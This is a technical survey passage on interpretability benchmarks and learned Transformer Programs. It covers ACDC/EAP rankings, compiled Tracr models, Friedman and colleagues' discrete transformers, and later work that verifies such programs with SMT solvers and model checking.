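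ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did best, closely followed by edge-based SP. Component-based SP was clearly worse, and ordinary EAP was the weakest.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's score on another randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues call an effect small only if it reaches 0.56. ACDC's advantage over edge-based SP is statistically significant but below that threshold, so it is negligible in size. Its advantage over component-based SP is large, whereas Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between those two methods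 on a smaller set of tasks.

The ranking may be due to very small gradients in the trained models, perhaps because training continued until they passed every test. SP and ordinary EAP depend on gradients. Tracr's sharp attention heads also have very small gradients, as the nearly flat curve for `target_pos` showed. In heads like these, gradient methods are likely to miss queries and keys more often than values, because a small change to a value directly changes the output.

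The ranking cannot show whether this happens, because it has no score for edges from an MLP layer to a query or key. The tools distinguish the three inputs to a head, but SIIT swaps only the outputs of whole heads and MLP layers. Gupta and colleagues explain that a trained model may therefore solve a task through its attention pattern, what its heads copy, or both. They cannot tell which from the program, so they merge query, key and value into a single head before scoring, and a tool that connected MLP 2 to the wrong input of head 3 would still get a perfect score.

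The choice of tasks limits the ranking further. In eight of the 16 models, every component in the circuit has the same effect when Gupta and colleagues replace it with its average value. This suggests that each of these circuits has only one component, which fits tasks such as checking whether a word has an odd number of letters and classifying tokens by their emojis. A circuit with one component has no MLP-to-attention dependency. The reversal model does have one, but Gupta and colleagues added that model later, so the comparison doesn't include it.

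### Comparing whole networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses models with known programs to test a different kind of tool, for checking whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing the algorithm. Four of its six permutation programs sort the list and check the result, and the other two count the numbers to find duplicates. Gupta and colleagues' technique produced the trained variants of each program, all of which are at least 96 per cent accurate.

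The method compares the internal representations of two models, $h_1$ and $h_2$. It draws a variant of $h_1$ with the same algorithm and checks whether $h_1$ is at least as similar to this variant as it is to $h_2$. It then does the same for $h_2$. After $n$ rounds there are $2n$ comparisons, and if $s$ of them favour the model's own variant, the "congruity" of the two models is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

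If the models use the same algorithm, their own variants should win about half of the comparisons, which puts $s$ close to $n$ and congruity close to 1. If the algorithms differ and the models' own variants always win, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0.

The average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Two models of the same program scored significantly higher than two models of different programs. The method therefore distinguished both individual programs and broader families of programs, although six programs for a single task are a narrow test.

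These scores compare whole networks, so none is specific to an edge from an MLP layer to a query or key. The method may also be unable to detect some differences in these edges. The two compiled versions of reversal, one with a computed query and one with a computed key, have identical residual streams on every input and differ only in $W_{QK}$. Comparing their representations would show no difference, and SIIT would not create one, because swapping a component's whole output has the same effect in both versions.

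### Are compiled models too easy?

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Tracr models are simpler than trained ones, partly because each feature has its own axis in the residual stream. The models also lack layer normalisation. In a model that has it, the size of the vector at a position affects the input to every later layer, so even a component irrelevant to the task can slightly change what the relevant ones receive. A tool can also exclude a Tracr model's idle layers just by detecting that they write nothing to the residual stream. The perfect scores of the sparse-autoencoder method depend on a similar contrast between active and inactive heads.

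Lindner and colleagues reply that researchers should treat a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not full validation. Passing it shows little about trained models, but a tool that cannot find a simple, clearly separated circuit is unlikely to find a tangled one. Thurnherr and Scheurer similarly recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned on the benchmark's sparse weights might work only on weights like those.

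The argument assumes that every good method for trained models also works on compiled ones. Thurnherr and Scheurer say that it should, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have. The sparse-autoencoder method, for example, normally compares inputs that activate a circuit with inputs that do not. A compiled model performs its one task on every input, so the test had to simulate the comparison. ACDC's low score on reversal is probably due more to the choice of corrupted inputs than to any weakness in the search. A failure on a compiled model is therefore evidence against a tool only after researchers have ruled out explanations like these.

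InterpBench answers part of the objection. Gradient descent sets the weights of its SIIT models, so features need not have their own axes, and components outside the circuit are not simply blank. In the running-fraction task, the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix had a divergence of 0.16 from that of an ordinarily trained model, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model (0 would mean identical distributions). Gupta and colleagues also used ACDC to remove components at a range of thresholds and recorded how accuracy changed. Over five tasks, the results for SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. ACDC found the edges at least as well in the Tracr models as in the SIIT models in all but five cases, which suggests that the trained versions are harder.

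Other differences remain. Each model still performs a single small task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because the models have too few features for the results to mean much. To make the architecture more realistic, they describe changes to the number and size of the heads and the width of the layers, but not to layer normalisation.

InterpBench models have more natural weights than Tracr's artificial ones, but their ground truth is less specific about MLP-to-attention dependencies. For the Tracr reversal model, the ground truth specifies that MLP 2 supplies head 3's query. For the corresponding InterpBench model, it specifies only that MLP 2 affects head 3. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models at a finer level than whole heads. For reversal, that could mean swapping only what head 3's query reads from MLP 2 and training the new model to match the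 compiled model's attention pattern as well as its answer.

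## Training a transformer that can be converted into code

For the models in Tracr and InterpBench, someone wrote a program first and then set or trained the weights to implement it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained a modified transformer on examples of a task and then automatically converted it into Python. The conversion is exact because they constrained the network so that any rules it learns have an equivalent in code. They call such a model a Transformer Program.

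In a Transformer Program, training determines whether an MLP layer's output feeds into a later head's query or key, and anyone can read the result in the code. We cannot learn from a compiled model whether training would produce this connection, because the programmer chose whether to include it.

### Variables, gates and match tables

The residual stream of a Transformer Program consists of separate blocks, one for each named variable. Every categorical variable is encoded as a one-hot vector of the same length, $k$. In the algorithmic tasks, $k$ equals the maximum sequence length, which is 8 or 16. The model starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions` (which RASP calls `indices`). Each head and each MLP then adds one variable in its own block, so no later step can change an earlier result.

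An ordinary head can mix a little of everything in the stream into its query. Here each head has three gates, which pick one variable each for the query, the key and the value. With $m$ variables in the stream, a gate is a list of $m$ entries, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_m$, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The query matrix is then

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{pmatrix}$$

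where $I_k$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. Multiplying the stream by $W_Q$ copies out the chosen block and ignores the others. If the variables are `tokens` and `positions`, the gate (0, 1) makes the position the query.

A $k \times k$ match table, $W_{\text{predicate}}$, determines which keys a query selects. It has a row for each query value and a column for each key value, and every row contains exactly one 1. The scores are

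$$S = (xW_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^T$$

so a pair of positions scores 1 if the table matches their values and 0 otherwise. Several query values can share a key value, but no query value can match two.

That last restriction is tighter than Tracr's. The row for a query of 4 can select the 3s but not the 1s, 2s and 3s together, so one head cannot implement the `<` in the handwritten sorting program. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed a row to contain several 1s. The models performed about as well but were harder to understand.

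The restriction also affects queries and keys differently. In a compiled model, $W_{QK}$ can absorb a function of a single one-hot variable on either side. In a Transformer Program, the match table can absorb any such function $f$ on the query side, because the row for $q$ can have its 1 at $f(q)$. It can't absorb $f$ on the key side if $f$ gives two keys the same result. For example, a head that should find a closing bracket of either type would need a row with two 1s, which the restriction doesn't allow. An MLP has to write a common value for ")" and "}" first, so this lookup has an MLP-to-attention dependency that a compiled model could avoid.

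After computing the scores, a categorical head reads from exactly one position (hard attention). If no key matches, it reads from the beginning-of-sequence token. If several match, it reads from the closest one, and it reads from its own position only if no other key matches. Reading from a single position keeps the output one-hot, so a later head can use it directly.

Two heads work together in this way in a small example. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the task is to output the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The first head of the learned program copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 receives an "a". The second head uses the current token as its query and these copies as its keys. The final "a" therefore matches the position of the 1, and the head copies the 1. The program, which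 contains no MLP, was right on every test input.

### Counting heads and lookup tables

A categorical head cannot count because it reads from only one position. Friedman and colleagues therefore added counting heads, which they call numerical attention. These also match a categorical query with categorical keys, but they sum a numerical value over all the matches. The stream starts with one numerical variable, `ones`, which is 1 at every position. A head that sums it outputs the number of matches, or 0 if there are none. In Tracr, `selector_width` needs a head and an MLP to compute this count.

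Each MLP is a lookup table that reads two variables, both categorical or both numerical, and writes one categorical variable. It uses a small network with one hidden layer, and the largest entry of the network's output determines the category. Because the inputs can take only finitely many values, running the network on every combination gives the complete table. Two categorical inputs with $k$ possible values each give $k^2$ entries, or 64 for $k = 8$ and 256 for $k = 16$. Two counts between 0 and 8 give 81 entries. Later counting heads can add up earlier counts, and with sequences of 8 tokens such a sum can reach 64.

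As in Tracr, queries and keys must be categorical, so an MLP must turn a count into a category before the count can affect where a later head attends. Any learned program that looks something up by a count must therefore include an attention head whose queries or keys depend on an MLP's output.

A count can also affect the answer without going into a lookup. After the last layer, a linear classifier adds up a learned weight for each feature in the stream and chooses the answer with the highest total. In the slides for their talk, Friedman and colleagues describe the model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier. The heads and MLPs become rules in the code, but the classifier remains a table of real-valued weights. A feature can influence the answer through this table even if no later head uses it.

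### Training with choices that harden

Gates and match tables contain only zeros and ones, so gradient descent, which works by small changes, can't train them directly. Trying every setting is also impractical, since even a single match table has $8^8$ settings (nearly 17 million) for $k = 8$ and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $k = 16$. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities. A gate has one adjustable number for each variable it could pick, and each row of a match table has one for each key value.

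At every training step, the method draws a softened sample from these probabilities, using a technique known as Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise $g_i$ to each number $z_i$ and computes

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose that three options stand at 3, 1 and 0 once the noise is in. At $\tau = 3$ they receive weights of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, so the head reads a mixture of three variables and the gradient carries information about all of them. At $\tau = 0.01$ the first option receives practically all the weight. The noise occasionally puts a less likely option on top, so training also tries alternatives. Hard attention gets the same treatment, since choosing a single position is also an all-or-nothing step.

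For the algorithmic tasks, Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, reducing it by the same factor at each step. At the end, they set every gate and every row to its most likely option. This makes the model discrete, so converting it to Python does not change its answers.

In the Python version, each head becomes a function that lists which key value each query value matches, and each MLP becomes a function that lists its output for each input. The converter shortens the code by grouping query values that share a key, turning an MLP's most common output into a default, and removing branches that can never run. This shortened the best program for checking brackets of one type from 9,975 lines to 892, and the best one for counting letters from 324 to 160. A standard Python debugger can step through a run and display every variable.

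### A mismatched bracket as a key

In one of the published examples, for the task Dyck-2, attention clearly depends on MLP output. The input is a string of round and curly brackets. At each position the model must output T if the string so far is balanced, P if it could still become balanced, and F if it cannot. For "({})" the answers are P, P, P and T. For "(}" they are P and F, because the second bracket closes the wrong type.

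The circuit that recognises such a pair has three parts:

1. A head in the first layer copies the previous token to each position.
2. An MLP reads the current token and the copy, and writes one of four values. For "(}" and "{)" it writes 13.
3. A head in the second layer uses the MLP's output as both key and value. Its query is the position.

The 13 is an arbitrary label that training happened to choose. Slightly shortened, the rule for the second-layer head reads:

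```
def predicate_1_2(position, mlp_0_0_output):
    if position == 3:
        return mlp_0_0_output == 4
    return mlp_0_0_output == 13
```

The input "(}()" is unbalanceable from its second bracket onward. Position 0 holds the beginning-of-sequence token, so the brackets are at positions 1 to 4.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | } | ( | ) |
| Previous token | Marker | ( | } | ( |
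| MLP output | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Key that the second head selects | 13 | 13 | 4 | 13 |

At position 4, the last two brackets form a correct pair, and nothing there indicates an error. The second head finds the 13 at position 2 and copies it to position 4, where the classifier can use it as evidence for F. If an experimenter replaced the 13 with a 0 before the second layer, position 4 would have no match, and the head would attend to the marker instead. If the experimenter changed the 13 only where the head reads its values, the head would still attend to position 2 but would copy a different value.

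The lookup needs an MLP because a head can use only one variable as its key, and "mismatched" depends on two variables at the key's position, the current token and the previous one. The MLP combines the two into one variable, reducing the 16 possible pairs of brackets to four values.

Position 3 is an exception. It selects a key of 4, so on this input the second head misses the mismatch just before that position. Training seems to have replaced the mismatch test at position 3 with a test for whether the string begins with a closing bracket, which also makes it invalid. The MLP writes 4 for five pairs, all with a closing bracket as their first symbol, so a 4 at position 2 means that the string began with one.

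The circuit also covers only adjacent brackets. In "(()}", the curly bracket closes the outer round one, but the adjacent pairs are "((", "()" and ")}", none of which produces a 13. The program has to detect this error in some other way, so the circuit accounts for only part of the program's accuracy.

### A count as a rule of thumb

The published example for the double histogram, which asks how many distinct tokens occur equally often, looks quite different. In the handwritten program by Weiss and colleagues, a select compares each position's count with every other count. The learned example also begins with counting, as one head counts how often the current token occurs. An MLP then reduces the count to two categories:

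```
def num_mlp_0_1(count):
    if count in {0, 1}:
        return 4
    return 0
```

(This MLP uses the same count for both of its inputs, so the converter could shorten it to a function of one.)

Friedman and colleagues then look at how the classifier uses this output. An output of 0, which means that the token occurs more than once, makes answers of 1 or 2 more likely and larger answers less likely. In a list of at most 8 tokens, two or more tokens rarely occur equally often if each occurs several times. An output of 4 makes answers above 1 more likely.

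On "0112", the counts are (1, 2, 2, 1), the MLP writes (4, 0, 0, 4), and the correct answers are (2, 1, 1, 2), so the rule of thumb points in the right direction at every position. It fails on "0001", where the final 1 is the only token that occurs once. Its answer should be 1, but the MLP's output of 4 makes larger answers more likely. On "001122", every answer should be 3, but the MLP's outputs of 0 favour 1 and 2. In these cases, other features have to outweigh the MLP's output.

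In the example, the count passes through an MLP and never becomes a query or key. The rest of the program may still use counts as queries or keys, since every later head can read the same variable and other MLPs may prepare counts for a lookup. Only checking the gates of all later heads would show whether the program compares counts as the handwritten one does.

### Results in 2023

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven tasks from the RASP paper. They used 16,000 examples for each task, with up to 16 tokens per example in the two bracket tasks and up to 8 in the others. They tried several model sizes and five random starts, chose the model that did best on separate validation data, and tested it on 2,000 new inputs. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the models had no counting heads or other numerical variables.

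| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | MLPs per layer | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3 | 8 | 2 | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Histogram | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100.0 | 83.20 |
| Double histogram | 3 | 4 | 2 | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | 3 | 8 | 4 | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Tokens by frequency (Most-Freq) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Dyck-1 (one type of bracket) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 99.30 | 99.43 |
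| Dyck-2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 99.09 | 99.17 |

The numbers of layers, heads and MLPs are for the first experiment. Accuracy is measured per token, which makes the programs look slightly better than scoring whole lists would. For the double histogram, 98.40 per cent accuracy could mean that as many as one list in eight contains an error.

A trained program can be highly accurate without resembling the handwritten one. The histogram program has only one layer, so none of its attention heads can use an MLP's output. The handwritten sorting program depends on counting smaller tokens, but trained programs sort at least as well without heads that count. In a smaller sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined, one first-layer head checks the list for a 1 when the query is an early position and for a 4 when the query is a later one. If it finds a 4, the classifier becomes more likely to output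 4 at positions 3 to 6. This head compares raw positions with raw tokens. With only 8 possible tokens and 8 places, a program can sort nearly every list by combining enough hints of this kind.

Such solutions should become harder to find as the lists and vocabularies grow, and the results suggest that they do. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size to 16, accuracy fell for both Transformer Programs and standard transformers, but much more for the programs. In the hardest setting, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks, where the programs have the advantage of a built-in counting head.

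The programs did better against standard transformers on natural language. In named entity recognition, a model labels the people, places and organisations in a sentence. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported entities that are correct with the share of real entities that the model found. The Transformer Program scored 76.1, a standard transformer 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label 66.2. Both transformers were small and started from the same ready-made word vectors, and they were not compared with the best systems of 2023.

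For language tasks, the program learns to describe each word with several categorical variables (four in the best entity model). One head copies one of these variables from the previous word. If the copied value is the one assigned to "at" and "In", the classifier becomes more likely to label the current word as a place. Here too, the head's query and key are raw positions.

On four text classification tasks, the programs came within 3 points of the standard transformer and beat it on two. On those two, classifying film reviews and subjective sentences, they were less than half a point ahead of a method that ignores word order. The result is therefore weak evidence that the programs' attention learned anything useful about these texts.

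### How often heads use MLP outputs

Friedman and colleagues also recorded which variables the heads read in programs with three layers and eight heads per layer, half of them categorical and half counting. The table gives the share of heads that read an MLP's output, excluding first-layer heads because they come before any MLP.

| Heads | As query | As key | As value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical, layer 2 | 29% | 0% | 21% |
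| Categorical, layer 3 | 21% | 8% | 17% |
| Counting, layer 2 | 46% | 25% | Not possible |
| Counting, layer 3 | 25% | 58% | Not possible |

Counting heads cannot use an MLP's output as a value because they add up numbers and MLPs output categories. All the published shares are multiples of 1/24, so each row probably covers 24 heads from six programs. If so, at least 14 of the 24 counting heads in the third layer depend on an MLP, because 14 read their key from one.

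Whether this is a lot depends on how often a gate would select an MLP output by chance, since every gate has to select something, even in a head that contributes nothing to the answer. In the second layer, a gate can select the tokens, the positions, or an output from one of four categorical heads or one of two or four MLPs, so a random choice would be an MLP output 25 or 40 per cent of the time. In the third layer, the figure would be 29 or 44 per cent. Categorical heads used MLP outputs as queries about as often as chance or less, and as keys less often than chance. Third-layer counting heads used them as keys more often than chance. These comparisons are rough because there are so few heads, and they count only what a head reads, not whether the answer depends on it.

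In the bracket circuit, a second-layer categorical head takes its key from an MLP. The survey contains no such head, so it either covers a different Dyck-2 program or leaves the task out. The circuit is a real example of attention depending on an MLP in this way, but such examples are apparently uncommon.

### Why training misses a known solution

A Transformer Program with two layers and one head per layer can reverse a sequence of any length up to its maximum. It follows the handwritten program, except that the first head gets the length by copying the position of the end-of-sequence token. But training from a random start never found this solution for longer inputs, with up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16.

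Friedman and colleagues then set parts of the model to the correct solution by hand and trained the rest, with three runs for each choice of parts. They trained the MLP's internal weights and the classifier in every run.

| What else training had to find | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Which variables the MLP reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| The first head's match table | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
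| Which variables the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| The second head's match table | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Which variables the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Everything | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

They conclude that attention is harder to train than the MLP, and that randomly initializing a single attention component is enough to make the model fail. The second claim is slightly too strong, because one run with a random match table in the first head still reached 99.1 per cent. Even with every listed component in place, one run reached only 80.8 per cent.

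The runs in which the second head had to find its own variables scored lowest. The MLP-to-attention dependency has to form in that head. The MLP's internal weights started at random, so its output was at first useless as an address, and selecting it would have done little to reduce the loss. As long as the gate selected something else, computing addresses in the MLP would have done little to reduce the loss either. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it by also giving the MLP its correct weights and training only the second head's gates. The explanation is incomplete in any case, because the first head's choice of variables also caused failures and does not involve an MLP output.

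Hard attention is less expressive than ordinary attention, and some tasks may be beyond it, but the case study shows that it can express reversal. The poor results on longer inputs for this task are therefore due to the difficulty of searching for discrete rules.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve both the search and the range of rules. They made three changes.

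First, as the temperature falls, training gradually moves the softened samples from softmax to sparsemax, which returns the set of weights closest to the scores that are non-negative and sum to 1. For options with scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax at a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while sparsemax gives exactly 1, 0 and 0. Unlikely options therefore get zero weight before the temperature gets close to zero.

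The second change adds scores to the yes/no rules. A head's attention becomes

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

where $A_{\text{cat}}$ comes from the match table, $A_{\text{score}}$ from a graded comparison of query and key, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. A small network computes $g$ from the difference between $A_{\text{cat}}$ and a reference pattern. The reference starts out uniform and ends up close to the single position that $A_{\text{cat}}$ selects.

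In the third change, counting heads add information about position to the numbers they sum, so their outputs no longer have to be whole numbers.

The second and third changes make it less clear that the code is still exact. By the end of training, $A_{\text{cat}}$ and its reference are nearly equal, so the network that computes $g$ receives almost the same input everywhere. The match table alone describes the attention only if that network outputs 1 or the conversion discards the scores. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that conversion follows the same principles as before, and the heads they print contain only yes/no rules. On the third change, Friedman and colleagues had warned that learned numerical inputs might make it impossible to list an MLP's possible inputs, and readers need that list to follow the step from a count to a later query or key.

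On most tasks accuracy hardly changed, because it was already close to 100 per cent. The largest differences were in the two hardest tasks.

| Task | Baseline (%) | Adaptive (%) | Friedman and colleagues, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 98.40 |
| Most-Freq | 76.44 | 80.80 | 75.69 |

The baseline is Lai-Dang and colleagues' own rerun of the earlier method. On the double histogram, the rerun scores more than 30 points below the original result, and the adaptive version does not reach the original either. The 25-point gain is therefore over a weak reproduction. They report using 10,000 training examples per task instead of 16,000, which may explain part of the shortfall. The gain on Most-Freq is smaller but holds against both the rerun and the original result, provided the tasks were equally hard. This is unclear because their text gives a maximum length of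 8 for Most-Freq, while their list of datasets gives an average of 16.

When each change was removed in turn on Most-Freq, accuracy fell most without the graded scores, to 75.01 per cent. Using only the new sampling method reduced accuracy to 73.61 per cent, below the baseline. The programs became shorter, from 1,334 to 894 lines for Most-Freq and from 5,520 to 827 for question classification. In entity recognition, F1 was 75.1, slightly below the baseline of 75.8.

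Longer inputs remained difficult. Accuracy on reversal fell from 99.99 per cent with 8 tokens and a vocabulary of 8 to 59.35 per cent with 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. The better score on the double histogram also doesn't show how the program solves the task. Neither of the two second-layer heads that Lai-Dang and colleagues print reads an MLP's output. One compares positions with positions, and the other uses an earlier head's output as its query and positions as its keys.

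## Checking and explaining a learned program

For the algorithmic tasks, Friedman and colleagues and Lai-Dang and colleagues report per-token accuracy on a sample of inputs, which can hide wrong answers and inputs on which a program fails. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, a preprint from October, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained programs for nine tasks and checked them more strictly.

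Three questions can have different answers: whether the architecture can express a correct program, whether training finds one, and whether anyone can confirm that the program is correct. For example, a correct Transformer Program exists for reversing longer inputs, but training from a random start never found it.

The checks go in this order:

1. Score complete answers as well as single tokens.
2. Test the soft model, the hard model and the extracted code separately.
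3. Use a solver to search for inputs that the program gets wrong.
4. If there are few enough possible inputs, run all of them.

### Whole answers

Lee and colleagues tried 48 model sizes on each of nine tasks, with one to four layers, 2 to 16 attention heads per layer and 2 to 8 MLPs per layer. They trained each size with five random seeds, for a total of 2,160 models. Seven of the tasks come from the original benchmark. The other two come from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a 2024 reproduction study by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. In both, the model adds two numbers of one or two digits each. One of the two tasks also puts a letter before every digit as a hint about its place.

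The table gives the best model for each task, starting with the lowest score for whole answers. Frequency ranking, called Most-Freq earlier, means listing the distinct tokens from most to least common, with ties broken by first appearance.

| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
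| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sorting | 100 | 100 |
| Histogram | 100 | 100 |

For addition, three quarters of the tokens are correct, but fewer than 3 per cent of the sums are. If errors were independent across five positions, 75 per cent token accuracy would make about 24 per cent of the sums correct. The gap is probably wider because the scorer also counts the filler tokens in the unused positions after the sum. Filler should be easier to predict than digits, so it raises token accuracy without raising the share of correct sums.

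The addition scores are not comparable with those from 2024. Lee and colleagues found two faults in the earlier data generator, which wrote each sum as a single token and limited the second number to one digit.

### Three versions of one model

The soft model is the network during training, when its heads can still mix several variables. The hard model keeps only the most likely option for each choice, and the extracted program is the hard model written in Python. Making the model hard can change many answers. In one addition run, the soft model got 90.50 per cent of whole answers right after 71 passes through the data, while the program Lee and colleagues extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16 per cent right.

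The two figures count different positions, because the soft score's mask includes the filler and the Python score's mask covers only the digits. This can't explain the drop, since leaving out positions can only make a whole answer easier to get right. A more likely reason is that the model was still spreading weight over several options. If the run followed the usual schedule, the temperature was about 1.3 at that point, and three options with scores of 3, 1 and 0 would have had weights of 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. Later layers had learned to work with such mixtures, but extraction kept only the highest-scoring option.

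Waiting until the choices harden helps only partly. The same run ended at 56.12 per cent after 500 passes. On the double histogram, with a different mix of training examples, all five soft models peaked above 99.89 per cent, but the final programs scored 32.01, 77.28, 92.10, 96.90 and 100 per cent.

### Searching for wrong answers

An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or for a proof that no such values exist. Lee and colleagues used an existing tool, Transformer Program Verification, which writes a hard model's operations and classifier weights as conditions for the Z3 solver. The tool then adds the condition that the output breaks the task's specification. Any solution describes an input that the program is expected to get wrong.

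Lee and colleagues ran the extracted Python on each input that Z3 found and accepted it as a counterexample only if the program's answer was wrong. Otherwise, they excluded the input and searched again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves that there is no solution, the program is correct for the input length being checked, provided that the conditions given to Z3 match the program and the specification matches the task. The specification for frequency ranking left out the order of ties. A violation was still a real error, but finding none would not have proved the ranking correct.

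The checks found errors in high-scoring programs. The reversal program turns [3, 1, 3] into [3, 3, 3]. The best addition program after retraining gives 31 for 19 + 22, as if it had dropped the carry. A Dyck-2 program outputs F at a mismatched bracket and then P at the next position, although no later bracket can repair a mismatch.

Solving soon becomes slow as inputs get longer. For the double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs of six tokens, and it had not finished after eight hours on inputs of seven. With six symbols, there are only $6^6 = 46{,}656$ six-token inputs and 279,936 seven-token inputs. Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 and found no errors. A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run, as with the $4^{15}$ (about a billion) strings of fifteen brackets of two types, but even then it may not finish. It reached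 its time limit on a six-layer Dyck-2 program that an ordinary test had already shown to be faulty.

Neither method covers longer inputs. Oosterlaar and colleagues tested these directly for most tasks, training on up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens and testing on inputs up to ten tokens longer. Histogram programs did about as well on the longer inputs as on the training data. Most other programs did worse, but improved when the training data covered a wider range of lengths. The difference makes sense if histogram programs mainly match tokens with tokens. Such matching works the same way at any position, while a rule for a position that never occurred in training is arbitrary.

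Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verify C-RASP programs for inputs of any length. C-RASP is a variant of RASP whose main operation counts the positions so far at which a condition holds. To check whether brackets are balanced, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets and marks a violation at each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the two totals are equal.

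Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, in which each counter equals its previous value plus 0 or 1. A model checker can then work from one position to the next instead of checking each input length separately. It can confirm, for instance, that a shorter program accepts exactly the same strings as a longer one. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. No such method can always succeed, because no algorithm can correctly determine for every C-RASP program even whether it accepts a trivial language.

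C-RASP also has no operation that compares a query with a key. A head can count the positions where a condition holds by using the condition as its value and attending evenly to all positions so far, or to a fixed window of them. The programs therefore need no MLP-to-attention dependencies, and the translation would have to be extended to cover a lookup by count. Jiang and colleagues find their programs by randomised search over code, without training a transformer, so their proofs apply to the programs and not to any trained network.

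*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check neural networks. It encodes small circuits directly and checks a symbolic explanation of circuits that are hard to encode. The largest case is a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The check covers three edges and 1,280 prompts, and it required removing the model's normalisation and replacing selected attention heads with programs.

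### A count of seven and no label for it

The best histogram program got every sampled answer right, but on an input of seven 4s it returns 6 at every position. The code shows that a counting head matches 4s with 4s and correctly outputs 7, but the classifier can only choose labels that appeared in the training data. Those labels stop at 6 because no training example contained the same token seven times.

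With six symbols and up to seven tokens, only six of the 335,922 possible inputs require a 7. Lee and colleagues ran a second model of the same size on every input. It failed on those six and on 36 of the 216 inputs in which a token occurs six times. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 failures about 78 per cent of the time. The missing label explains only the six failures on inputs that require a 7, since the model did have a label for 6.

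Lee and colleagues then retrained the model, using inputs with high counts for 45 per cent of the examples. In most of these, a single token filled the whole input. All five retrained models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. (This test used the hard models, not the extracted code.)

The trace of one retrained program on seven 4s shows that it counts 7 at each position and then adds these counts to get 49. The classifier combines both numbers with its other evidence, so the program does not simply read the answer off its count.

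| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count by itself favours the wrong label, and the sum of counts outweighs it.

The same remedy did not work for sorting. The five baseline models each failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. One, for example, turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Adding high-count examples to the training data fixed errors like this but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48, perhaps because repeated hard examples displaced varied ordinary ones. Of 30 models retrained using six recipes, only one sorted every input correctly. A model trained from the same random start on a slightly different mixture failed on 14 inputs, so Lee and colleagues do not claim to have a reliable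 fix.

Changes to the data helped addition most. A better balance of one-digit and two-digit numbers, along with more examples, raised whole-answer accuracy from 2.73 to 58.48 per cent without hints and from 39.66 to 65.20 per cent with them. Further changes to model size and training time raised the best results to 76.30 per cent without hints and 84.22 per cent with them.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

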